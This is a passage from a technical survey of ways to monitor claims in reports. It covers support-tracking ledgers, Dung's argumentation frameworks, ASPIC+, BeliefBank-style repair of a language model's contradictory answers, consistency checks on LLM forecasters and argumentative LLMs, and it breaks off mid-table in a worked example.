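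The ledger has no out-lists and handles only one context at a time. Whoever enters a claim declares its sufficient sets, so the ledger never merges labels and avoids the exponential computation. In an archive with 100,000 each of claims, evidence records and decisions, tracing the effects of one rejected piece of evidence took about 0.2 seconds. The complete update took 65 seconds, mainly because the ledger checks and rewrites the whole archive each time.

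The ledger also leaves out nogoods. If a live claim has valid evidence against it, the ledger marks the claim "contested" and blocks any manuscript sentence that relies on it. It doesn't try to find the source of the conflict, and Kumar and colleagues state that it neither weighs arguments nor revises beliefs. This seems reasonable for a monitor, since it leaves the decision to a person.

The drawback is that a conflict affects only the claim where somebody entered it. In the pump example, the meter reading would make C contested. But H, the average power, relies on the log and the meter together, and the ledger still counts both as valid evidence. H would therefore remain supported unless somebody separately entered evidence against it, whereas de Kleer's system empties H's label automatically.

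Kumar and colleagues compared the ledger with simple versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems on 3,600 simulated revisions. A separate reference program computed which claims, decisions and sentences each revision should affect. Both truth maintenance systems matched its results every time, and the ledger matched them in 3,551 cases. In 25 of the other 49, the ledger did not report a sentence that it had already blocked. The remaining 24 occurred because the ledger could not store two different relations between the same claim and the same piece of evidence. The comparison shows that the mapping is right, but all the programs worked from the same recorded links.

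In another simulation, the researchers tested the effect of errors in those links by damaging the records in different ways and counting how many sentences stayed approved after losing their support.

| Error in the recorded links | Unsupported sentences still approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of links missing | 24.2% |
| 10% spurious links | 23.4% |
| 30% spurious links | 61.2% |
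| Every "both are needed" entered as "either is enough" | 57.1% |

The exact percentages depend on the artificial mix of claims, but a small share of missing links did disproportionate damage. If a claim needs three pieces of evidence and the record omits one, the ledger will not change when that one fails. Spurious links do harm by giving a claim a second source of support that doesn't exist. The last row shows the misreading that could occur with "The log and the invoice support the output figure", even when no link is missing.

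Kumar and colleagues also ran 13 real corrections to scientific software through the ledger. One correction to TabPFN, a prediction model for tabular data, changed a predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.21. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support when the old result was replaced and regained it once the new result was checked. But the developers had written the claims and links themselves, so this tested whether the ledger tracks support correctly, not whether an agent would have recorded the right links. They have planned but not yet run a study of at least 60 corrections, in which independent annotators would identify the dependencies without seeing the ledger's.

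## Dung's argumentation frameworks (1995)

When pieces of evidence in the AutoResearch ledger disagree, the ledger marks the claim as contested and leaves a person to resolve the disagreement. An argumentation framework goes further and determines which sides of a dispute can be accepted. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, sets out to formalize the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best."

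Dung's first example is an argument between two people, X and Y, whose countries are at war. X blames Y's government for blocking negotiations, because it doesn't recognize X's government. Y replies that X's government doesn't recognize Y's either. X then calls Y's government a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it. If the exchange stops there, Y's reply fails and X's original accusation stands again.

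### Attacks and extensions

A framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation that specifies which arguments attack which. Dung ignores the internal structure of arguments, so a framework is a graph with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. In the pump example, each line of reasoning becomes a separate argument.

| Argument | Reasoning | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | The log is accurate, so pump 2 ran all March. | b |
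| b | The meter is accurate, so pump 2 drew no power on 9 March. | a, e1 |
| e1 | The log is accurate, so pump 2 ran all March, so the output figure is right. | none |
| e2 | The invoice is accurate, so the output figure is right. | none |

Besides a, argument b attacks e1, because e1 also relies on the pump having run all March. The final conclusion of e1 is about the output figure and doesn't contradict b, so e1 does not attack b.

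Three definitions determine which arguments can stand together:

- A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

The set {e1, e2} is conflict-free but not admissible, since b attacks e1 and neither member attacks b. Adding argument a makes the set admissible, because a attacks b.

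Dung uses these concepts to define several kinds of extension. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no other admissible set contains. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

The pump example has two preferred extensions, {a, e1, e2} and {b, e2}, and both are also stable. Its grounded extension is {e2}. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but some frameworks have no stable extension.

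### Computing the grounded extension

For a finite framework, a short procedure finds the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Any arguments left over are undecided. In the pump example, step 1 accepts e2, which attacks nothing, so the procedure stops with a, b and e1 undecided.

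Suppose a technician then reports that the meter was disconnected on 9 March. This adds an argument m, which attacks b. Step 1 now accepts m and e2, step 2 rejects b, and step 3 accepts a and e1. Doyle's system can also restore the log, but this procedure had never rejected it.

### Cautious and permissive monitors

A cautious monitor would approve only claims supported by an argument in the grounded extension. In the pump report, it would approve the output figure because the invoice supports it, and flag the running time and the power reading as undecided.

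A permissive monitor would approve any claim supported in at least one preferred extension. It would approve the output figure, but also both "Pump 2 ran all March" and "Pump 2 drew no power on 9 March", which conflict. To avoid endorsing a contradiction, it would have to report the two preferred extensions as alternatives. The permissive test is more useful for finding claims to reject, because an argument that belongs to no preferred extension cannot be defended, whichever side of each conflict one takes.

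A third policy is to approve an argument only if it belongs to every preferred extension. In the original pump example this gives the same result as the grounded extension, but it can approve more. For example, an unsigned note might say that pump 2 started up only on 9 March, so an invoice for the full month must be wrong. The log and the meter both contradict the note, and the station trusts either of them over it. The argument from the note therefore attacks e2, and both a and b attack that argument. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. But each preferred extension contains either a or b, and either one defends e2. The third policy would therefore still approve the output figure, while the cautious monitor would approve nothing.

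The policies also differ in how much computation they need. Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models*, a report on a contest between argumentation solvers, list the known results:

| Problem | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in at least one extension? | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
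| Is it in every extension? | polynomial time | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this set an extension? | polynomial time | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Does an extension exist? | always | always | NP-complete |

If a permissive monitor stores an admissible set containing the argument, an auditor can check that set directly, just as with a stored labeling. For a coNP-complete problem, "no" answers can come with evidence that is quick to check. The Π₂ᵖ-complete problem appears harder than both. To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, one has to produce that extension, and confirming that no larger admissible set contains the extension is itself coNP-complete.

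These are worst cases, and a modern solver may easily handle a report with a few dozen arguments. The cautious policy is still easier to audit, because anyone can recompute the grounded extension from the stored graph in polynomial time and get the same answer.

### The link to truth maintenance

Dung proves that a logic program can be translated into a framework whose stable extensions correspond exactly to the program's answer sets. Each argument in this framework is a derivation of a conclusion, together with the "not" conditions it relies on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's "not" conditions.

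Elkan's theorem, which Beck cites, connects answer sets to the legal labelings of Doyle's system. Combined with the correspondence between answer sets and stable extensions, it means that the legal labelings of a set of justifications correspond to stable extensions. In Doyle's terms, one argument attacks another when it establishes a node in an out-list that the other depends on.

In the pump example, Doyle's backtracker adds either "the log is wrong because the meter is accurate" or "the meter is wrong because the log is accurate". If the problem solver instead adds both, there are two legal labelings. The one with the log as the culprit corresponds to {b, e2}, and the one with the meter as the culprit corresponds to {a, e1, e2}.

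The grounded extension also corresponds to the well-founded model in logic programming. Unlike Doyle's labels, this model can leave statements undecided, which matters most for odd loops. The station's three rules of thumb about the log, the meter and the invoice form a ring of three attacks, so there is no stable extension, just as there was no legal labeling. The grounded extension leaves the three arguments undecided and can still accept unrelated arguments in the report.

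A knowledge base can be correct and still have no stable extension, though many researchers at the time thought this impossible. Dung's counterexample has five people trying to pair off. Two of them love each other, and the other three form a love triangle in which each loves the next. The framework describes these people accurately, but it has no stable extension because no stable arrangement exists for the three. Its one preferred extension contains the happy couple.

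A monitor based on stable extensions would also need to handle the case where none exist. Gaggl and colleagues point out that every argument then counts, by definition, as belonging to all of them. A monitor that approved whatever belongs to every stable extension would therefore approve the entire report. The same thing happens when an engine tests entailment from inconsistent premises.

Dung also shows how to translate in the other direction, from a framework to a logic program. Besides the list of attacks, the program needs only two rules:

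- X is acceptable if X is not defeated.
- X is defeated if some acceptable Y attacks X.

The answer sets of this program give the stable extensions, and its well-founded model gives the grounded extension. An auditor could read these rules in a few seconds, though the solver that runs them would still need checking.

### What the graph leaves out

The engine receives only points and arrows, with no information about why one argument attacks another, how strong either is, or what they are made of. If the translator omits b's attack on e1, then e1 has no attacker and the grounded extension becomes {e1, e2}. The monitor would then accept an argument that depends on pump 2 having run all March while leaving that claim undecided. The engine could not detect the inconsistency, because nothing in the graph connects e1 to a.

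Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, warn against drawing such graphs directly from ordinary language. One of their examples, which they take from an earlier paper, is a discussion about whether to go hiking:

- Tom says there is time for a hike.
- Ben says the clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel.
- Tom replies that the clouds are only early mist, and the day will be sunny.
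- Dan says they aren't mist, so it will stay cloudy, but they won't grow, so it won't rain and the hike can go ahead.

The earlier paper first draws this as a chain in which each remark attacks the one before it. Dan's remark then defeats Tom's reply, which leaves Ben's argument for canceling undefeated, even though Dan thinks they should go. The paper fixes this by adding an attack from Dan's remark to Ben's and a new "support" relation, so the hike goes ahead. Prakken and de Winter instead write out the reasoning behind each remark. In their version, rain, sun and dry clouds are three conflicting forecasts, and nothing in the conversation settles which is right, so the hike remains undecided. The same four remarks therefore produce three different verdicts, depending on how they are drawn as a graph.

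Structured argumentation tries to fix this by building arguments from explicit premises and rules, and deriving the attacks from them. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe one of the main approaches. ASPIC+ has two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, while a defeasible rule only creates a presumption in its favor. There are three ways to attack an argument:

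- Undermining targets an uncertain premise. Evidence that somebody copied the log from February undermines a.
- Rebutting targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The meter argument rebuts a if the step from the log to the running time is defeasible.
- Undercutting targets a defeasible step itself. If someone argues that pump 2 drew no power and therefore did not run, the discovery that it was on the diesel generator undercuts that step without casting doubt on the meter.

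Anything that attacks an argument also attacks every larger argument that contains it. Since b attacks a and e1 contains a, the program derives the attack from b to e1, so the translator can't omit it.

The translator still has to classify the rules correctly. Nothing can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule, because anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. If the translator treats the step from the log to the running time as strict, the meter evidence can count against argument a only by attacking the premise that the log is accurate. Classifying rules is the same kind of decision as sorting statements into premises and assumptions in Doyle's system.

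ASPIC+ also lets users rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker, but undercutting attacks always succeed. If the station trusts the meter more than the log, a's attack on b fails, and the grounded extension becomes {b, e2}. The monitor would then approve the power reading, reject the claim that the pump ran all March, and still approve the output figure.

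The framework allows any ranking of arguments, and the choice of ranking can reverse the conclusion. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in a university library. Snoring counts as misbehavior, and the library can deny access to people who misbehave, but another rule lets professors keep their access. One method compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the professor loses access if the rule about denying access has priority over the rule about professors. Another compares each argument's weakest links. If the rule that snoring is misbehavior is the weakest of the three, and the evidence of snoring is also relatively weak, the professor keeps access.

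Modgil and Prakken report that the first method seems to suit legal rules, while the second, the weakest-link method, seems to suit empirical reasoning. In a parallel example, someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish and so probably likes whisky, but the same person loves fitness and so probably doesn't. Doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that they like whisky. The weakest-link method therefore looks more appropriate for monitoring factual claims like those in the pump report.

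Assumption-based argumentation, which Dung credits to Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski, uses a single kind of attack. Each argument uses rules to derive a conclusion from a set of assumptions, and each assumption has a contrary. An argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions. In the pump example, an argument from the meter to "the log is wrong" would attack both a and e1, since both assume that the log is accurate. The sets of assumptions closely resemble de Kleer's environments, but here the program also computes extensions.

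Both approaches give an auditor more to inspect than a bare graph, but they also require the translator to supply more. A single wrong rule can produce several wrong attacks.

### Language models as the arguing parties

Researchers have used language models both to write arguments and to decide which ones attack each other. Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?*, tried this with a compressed version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The model wrote three short answers to each question and three arguments for each answer, then checked the arguments for conflicts. A solver computed the grounded extension, or a preferred extension if the grounded one was empty. The model received a summary of the accepted arguments before writing its final answer.

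On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the average score rose from 5.96 to 6.09 out of 10. GPT-4 did the scoring, and a human checked its grades. Scores rose slightly in five of the eight categories, stayed the same in mathematics, and fell slightly in writing and roleplay. This is weak evidence that the method helps, and it doesn't show whether the model identified conflicts correctly. The fallback to a preferred extension would also be a poor choice for a monitor, because it can mean accepting one side of a conflict that the grounded extension leaves undecided.

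*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, April 2026) treats an empty grounded extension as a result worth reporting. Its system gives an AI agent several memories of the same events, each organized around a different goal. In the test scenario, a company has given a client, Meridian, a 15% discount. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions represent relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning. Each copy decides which of eight observations to store and how to describe them. The relationship strategy copy records the discount as a sign of trust, the risk management copy as a pricing precedent, and the financial planning copy as a loss of margin.

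When a user asks a question, each perspective proposes an answer from its own memory and can then attack the others' proposals. A simple program computes the grounded extension. If the extension contains one proposal, the system presents it. If it contains several, the system combines them. If it is empty, the system presents all the proposals and explains that they conflict.

| Question | Attacks | Grounded extension |
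|---|---|---|
| Should we extend similar terms to the client's subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | empty |

On the last question, each perspective attacked both of the others. Relationship strategy wanted the review to focus on repairing the partnership, risk management on compliance, and financial planning on recovering margin. Every proposal had attackers, so the procedure had nothing to accept in step 1. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) states the general rule that the grounded extension is non-empty exactly when at least one argument has no attackers. Each proposal could still defend itself by attacking its attackers, so there were three preferred extensions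 with one proposal each. A permissive monitor would have called each of the three acceptable, but no two of them together.

However, an empty grounded extension doesn't always mean that all the proposals attack one another. For the question about risk exposure, risk management attacked both other proposals, and financial planning attacked only relationship strategy. If financial planning had also attacked risk management, every proposal would have had an attacker and the grounded extension would have been empty. Under Sadowski and Chudziak's rule, the system would then have presented all three proposals as legitimate alternatives. But relationship strategy attacked neither of the others and would have belonged to no preferred extension, so the system could have left it out by also checking the preferred extensions.

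That one extra attack would also have changed the verdict from one accepted proposal to none. Risk management won partly because neither of the others replied, and whether a language model replies can depend on how someone words its instructions. The program always gives the same verdict for a given graph, but it doesn't catch errors in the attacks a machine has drawn.

An attack in this system is a claim that another proposal would mislead the user in the context of the question. Two proposals can attack each other even if every statement in both is true, as when one lists compliance problems and the other lists margin losses. The grounded extension therefore selects which perspective to show but does not check whether the claims are accurate. A monitor of factual claims would need a stricter definition of attack, based on contradiction or a specific reason to doubt a premise or step.

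Sadowski and Chudziak write, "We make no efficacy claim." They ran four questions on one scenario and did not compare the system with simpler forms of retrieval or test whether the explanations help users. They acknowledge that with only three perspectives, simpler rules could have reached the same outcomes. The models did not attack indiscriminately in these four cases, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so. The system leaves a usable audit record because it stores each attack with its reason, so a reader can dispute a reason and recompute the result without it.

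## BeliefBank, which repairs a model's contradictory answers (2021)

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores a language model's yes-or-no answers outside the model and uses a solver to automatically change answers that conflict with the rest. Rashomon Memory, a later system, instead reports an unresolved conflict and leaves the choice to the user.

BeliefBank was an early attempt to pair a language model with a store of beliefs, and it relied on people to supply the constraints. In 2022 and 2023, researchers built successors in which models supplied the constraints instead. A related line of work, still active in 2026, uses contradictions to estimate how much to trust a model when nobody knows the right answers.

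### How the solver chooses what to change

Each BeliefBank entry has a sentence, a label of "true" or "false", and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in that label. Weighted constraints connect the sentences. For example, "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8, which is the penalty for labeling "a poodle is a dog" true and "a poodle has a tail" false.

Changing an answer also carries a penalty, based on the model's confidence in that answer. The solver looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty, a problem called weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability).

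Suppose the model answers with confidence 0.9 that a swallow is a bird and with confidence 0.6 that it is a fish. A constraint with weight 1.0 rules out anything being both.

| Swallow is a bird | Swallow is a fish | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1.0, for breaking the constraint |
| true | false | 0.6, for changing the fish answer |
| false | true | 0.9, for changing the bird answer |
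| false | false | 1.5, for changing both answers |

The solver changes the fish answer because that carries the smallest penalty. If the two confidences were swapped, it would change the bird answer instead, even though that answer is true.

Other answers can prevent this mistake. Suppose that, with the confidences swapped, the model also answers with confidence 0.8 that a swallow has feathers, and there is a constraint of weight 0.5 that anything with feathers is a bird. Changing the bird answer would now break that constraint too, for a total penalty of 1.1, while the penalty for changing the fish answer would be only 0.9. Something similar happened when the model answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that it is a plant would have clashed with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver changed the vertebrate answer instead.

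The solver can also make a correct answer wrong when several weak constraints together outweigh a strong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat" because rats, like cats, catch mice and have tails.

AGM revision needs a ranking of beliefs but does not provide one. BeliefBank uses the model's confidences as that ranking, though they come from the same model that made the errors. In the pump report, the solver would keep whichever of C and D the model was more confident about, and nobody would have checked the log or the meter.

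BeliefBank also feeds stored answers back to the model by adding three earlier answers about the same animal or plant to the prompt before a new question. The model answered that swallows have gills when asked directly, but answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. Feedback can also spread errors. An earlier wrong answer, that a poodle is not a mammal, led the model to deny that a poodle is a dog, which it had otherwise got right.

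### How it measures consistency

The consistency score covers only constraints whose condition the system accepts. It equals 1 − τ, where τ is the share of these constraints whose conclusion the system rejects.

BeliefBank writes each exclusion as two rules, here "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird". (Breaking the exclusion therefore carries twice the penalty shown in the table above, which doesn't change the outcome.) When the model accepts both swallow statements, both rules apply and fail, so consistency is 0%. After the solver changes either answer, only one rule applies, and it holds, so consistency is 100% whether the solver rejected the false statement or the true one.

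### What the experiment found

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple true-or-false statements about 85 animals and plants. The model was Macaw, which is built for question answering. The 2,612 constraints included 1,836 implications, which people selected by hand from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts. The rest were exclusions, based on the assumption that neighboring categories in existing taxonomies do not overlap.

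The questions arrived in ten batches. The experiment compared the unrepaired answers with those from three setups: the solver alone, feedback alone, and both together. The feedback used either random answers about the same animal or plant, or the answers most likely to clash with the new one. These were the scores after the last batch.

| Setup | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired answers | 69.3% | 72.5% |
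| Feedback, random | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Feedback, most relevant | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Solver and most relevant feedback | 86.6% | 97.0% |

F1 combines the share of the system's "true" labels that are correct with the share of true statements that it labels true. Random feedback raised F1 by 8.5 points but barely changed consistency, so one measure can improve without the other.

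Macaw's errors were unusually well suited to this repair. It labeled about 98% of the true statements correctly, but only about 54% of the statements it labeled true were actually true. For example, it answered that a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusions can turn many of these wrong "true" answers into "false", but they would probably help less with a model whose errors were more evenly balanced.

To build the answer key, the researchers labeled some statements by hand and derived the other labels from the same human-supplied implications and exclusions that the solver used. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore reflects agreement with rules the solver already had. The experiment shows that a solver can make good use of reliable constraints, but it doesn't show where a monitor would get them for ordinary prose.

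In a small additional test, a person corrected the errors in the bank after the first batch, an average of six errors. This raised final accuracy and consistency by two points each, not counting the effect of the corrections themselves.

### Systems that supply their own constraints

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3 to explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then repeated this for each explanation. They kept the branches where GPT-3 labelled the final explanation true and its negation false, or the reverse. A small second model identified which explanations entailed or contradicted one another, and a MaxSAT solver chose the answer. Accuracy on Com2Sense, a test of common sense, was 72.5%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary prompting.

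ConCoRD also uses a second model to find the constraints. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, gave it pairs of answers and had it estimate whether one entailed or contradicted the other. On BeliefBank's statements, this raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914. When the researchers used BeliefBank's hand-collected constraints instead, F1 reached only 0.862, although consistency was slightly higher, at 0.934 compared with 0.920. The more consistent answers were therefore less accurate. (The unrepaired F1 is much higher here than in the BeliefBank paper, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.)

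Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained a model to write premises for a candidate answer, then asked it whether it accepted each premise and the inference from them. Human judges found that more than 70% of the resulting chains clearly showed how the answer followed. The checking step matters because the model will write an argument for almost anything, such as that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. Unlike BeliefBank, Entailer does not resolve contradictions.

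*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents REFLEX, a system built on top of Entailer that combines these generated arguments with a MaxSAT repair. For each question, REFLEX builds a graph with more than 350 nodes on average. On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from 86–88% to about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9%, from 74.0% to 75.0%, and from 80.2% to 80.0%.

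One explanation for the difference is the source of the constraints. BeliefBank's constraints contained information that Macaw lacked, and ConCoRD gets its constraints from a second model. REFLEX uses one model for the answers, the supporting statements and the rules, so if that model is confidently wrong, the graph may contain more support for the error. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models and questions.

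The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a necessary rule, and in another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief. About 10% involved an ambiguous sentence. For example, one question asked which type of reservoir "could always provide freshwater", and the expected answer was mountain glaciers. The model took "always" literally and rejected glaciers because they will not always be there.

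The more recent system in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a solver to locate contradictions. It turns each new answer into a formula and adds it to the formulas from earlier answers. If they cannot all be true, the solver returns an "unsat core", a subset that already contains a contradiction, similar to one of de Kleer's nogoods. This gives an auditor fewer answers to investigate, though it doesn't identify which one is wrong.

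### Contradictions as evidence when there is no answer key

In all these experiments, the correct answers were known. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr consider tasks where people cannot tell whether an individual answer is right. They check whether a model's answers satisfy relations that must hold between the correct answers, whatever those are. If the model's answers violate such a relation, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

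They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, but the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions. A targeted search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random inputs can be misleading.

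Language models failed far more often when forecasting. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. On a harder check that used conditional probabilities, GPT-4 had large violations in 58.8% of cases. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation reduced the negation failures to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues warn that even a model that passes every check may be wrong.

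*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such violations by the profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. At those odds, a bet that pays 50 cents if the first candidate loses costs 20 cents, and so does the same bet against the second. At least one candidate must lose, so a bettor who spends 40 cents on both bets gets back at least 50.

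*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a related measure to test whether inconsistency predicts error. The study compared forecasters built on eight language models, with different prompts, on questions whose outcomes had since become known. It measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). In this table, a positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

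| Consistency check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a second way of scoring violations, the correlations for all ten checks were 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the relationship. A model's error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also correlated with its forecasting error, but less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to add some information about a forecaster, but these correlations compare whole forecasters, while a monitor has to identify which individual answers to doubt.

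A model could also pass the simpler checks, such as negation and paraphrase, by answering "50%" to every question, though its forecasts would be useless. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit made them more consistent on the targeted checks, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Training for accuracy may improve consistency more than training for consistency improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training models on the outcomes of forecasts reduced their violations on this benchmark.

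### Measurements on current models

Simple checks have become less useful as models have improved. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two of them, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models from 2026 on a harder one, the law of total probability. If an unknown fact z has several possible values, the probability of an event X must satisfy

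P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z),

where the sum runs over all values of z.

In one test item, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the prompt contains evidence about which it is. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the figure implied by its other answers.

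The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, the two most consistent models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gaps. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with large gaps had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with small gaps. This is better evidence for a monitor than a comparison between forecasters, because it concerns individual answers. Potash points out that part of the relationship is automatic, since two very different estimates cannot both be close to the truth.

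Asking again reduces only some of these inconsistencies. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording of the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's remained when the question was reworded.

The gap also doesn't show which estimate to keep. When the gap was large, the figure implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A repair rule that always kept the same kind of estimate would therefore improve one model's answers and make the other's worse.

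The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. GPT-6.1 Sol had large gaps in only 2 of 130 cases. Its average gap was 0.08 in log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, but its average error was 0.34, so most of its error seems to have been the same in both estimates. Some of this error came from prompts that used words like "usually" instead of numbers, where a model can reasonably choose a different number from the one in the answer key.

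In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair inconsistent answers. For each forecast, they generated related questions and collected answers from a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score, where a decrease is an improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Violations removed |
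|---|---|---|
| Project onto the set of consistent forecasts | −2.8% | all |
| Ask a language model to fix them, without special training | +4.0% | all |
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | about half |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | more than 80% |

Projection is the closest of these to BeliefBank's method, because it adjusts the forecasts to satisfy the constraints without considering the reasons behind the forecasts. Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy only slightly. The untrained language model also removed every violation, but it made the forecasts worse.

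The trained model did best, but without the reasoning behind each forecast, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This supports the idea in truth maintenance that a system needs a record of its reasons for a belief to revise it well. But the trained model also learned from the outcomes of past forecasts. It is also a language model itself, so an auditor, who can add up BeliefBank's penalties by hand, would have no comparable way to check why this model changed a forecast.

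## Argumentative language models, which weigh reasons for and against a claim (2024)

An argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, uses a formula that anyone can work out by hand for its last step, instead of a trained model like the one that reconciled forecasts. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write arguments for and against a claim and score each one. The formula combines these scores into a strength for the claim between 0 and 1, and the system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

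The system gives arguments degrees of strength, whereas each of Dung's extensions simply includes or excludes an argument. The system also has no "undecided" verdict. If the arguments for and against a claim balance exactly and nothing else favors the claim, its strength is 0.5 and the system labels it false.

### Scores and strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score is the argument's strength before the other arguments are considered. In an ArgLLM, the framework is a tree. The claim is the argument at the root, and every other argument attacks or supports exactly one argument above it.

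The system works in three steps:

1. The language model writes one argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it, unless it finds no convincing argument for that side. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of these two arguments, which gives a tree of up to seven arguments, including the claim.
2. The same model gives each argument a base score, which covers both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes its target. The claim gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true.
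3. The formula computes the strengths from the bottom of the tree upward.

The main experiments use a formula called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". For each argument, it first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the attackers into one number, and does the same for the supporters:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are no attackers or no supporters, F is 0 for that side. Let a be the combined attack, s the combined support and b the base score. The argument's final strength is then:

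- b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if the support is stronger
- b − b × (a − s) if the attack is stronger
- b if they are equal

A lead of 0.15 for the supporters therefore moves the strength 15% of the way from b to 1, and the same lead for the attackers moves it 15% of the way from b to 0.

### The Kepler example

One published example is the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". Direct questioning and step-by-step reasoning both gave the answer "false", but the ArgLLM labeled the claim true. Its supporting argument, that Kepler's works were once controversial, scored 0.85, and its attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, scored 0.70. The result depends on the claim's own base score.

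| Base score of the claim | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
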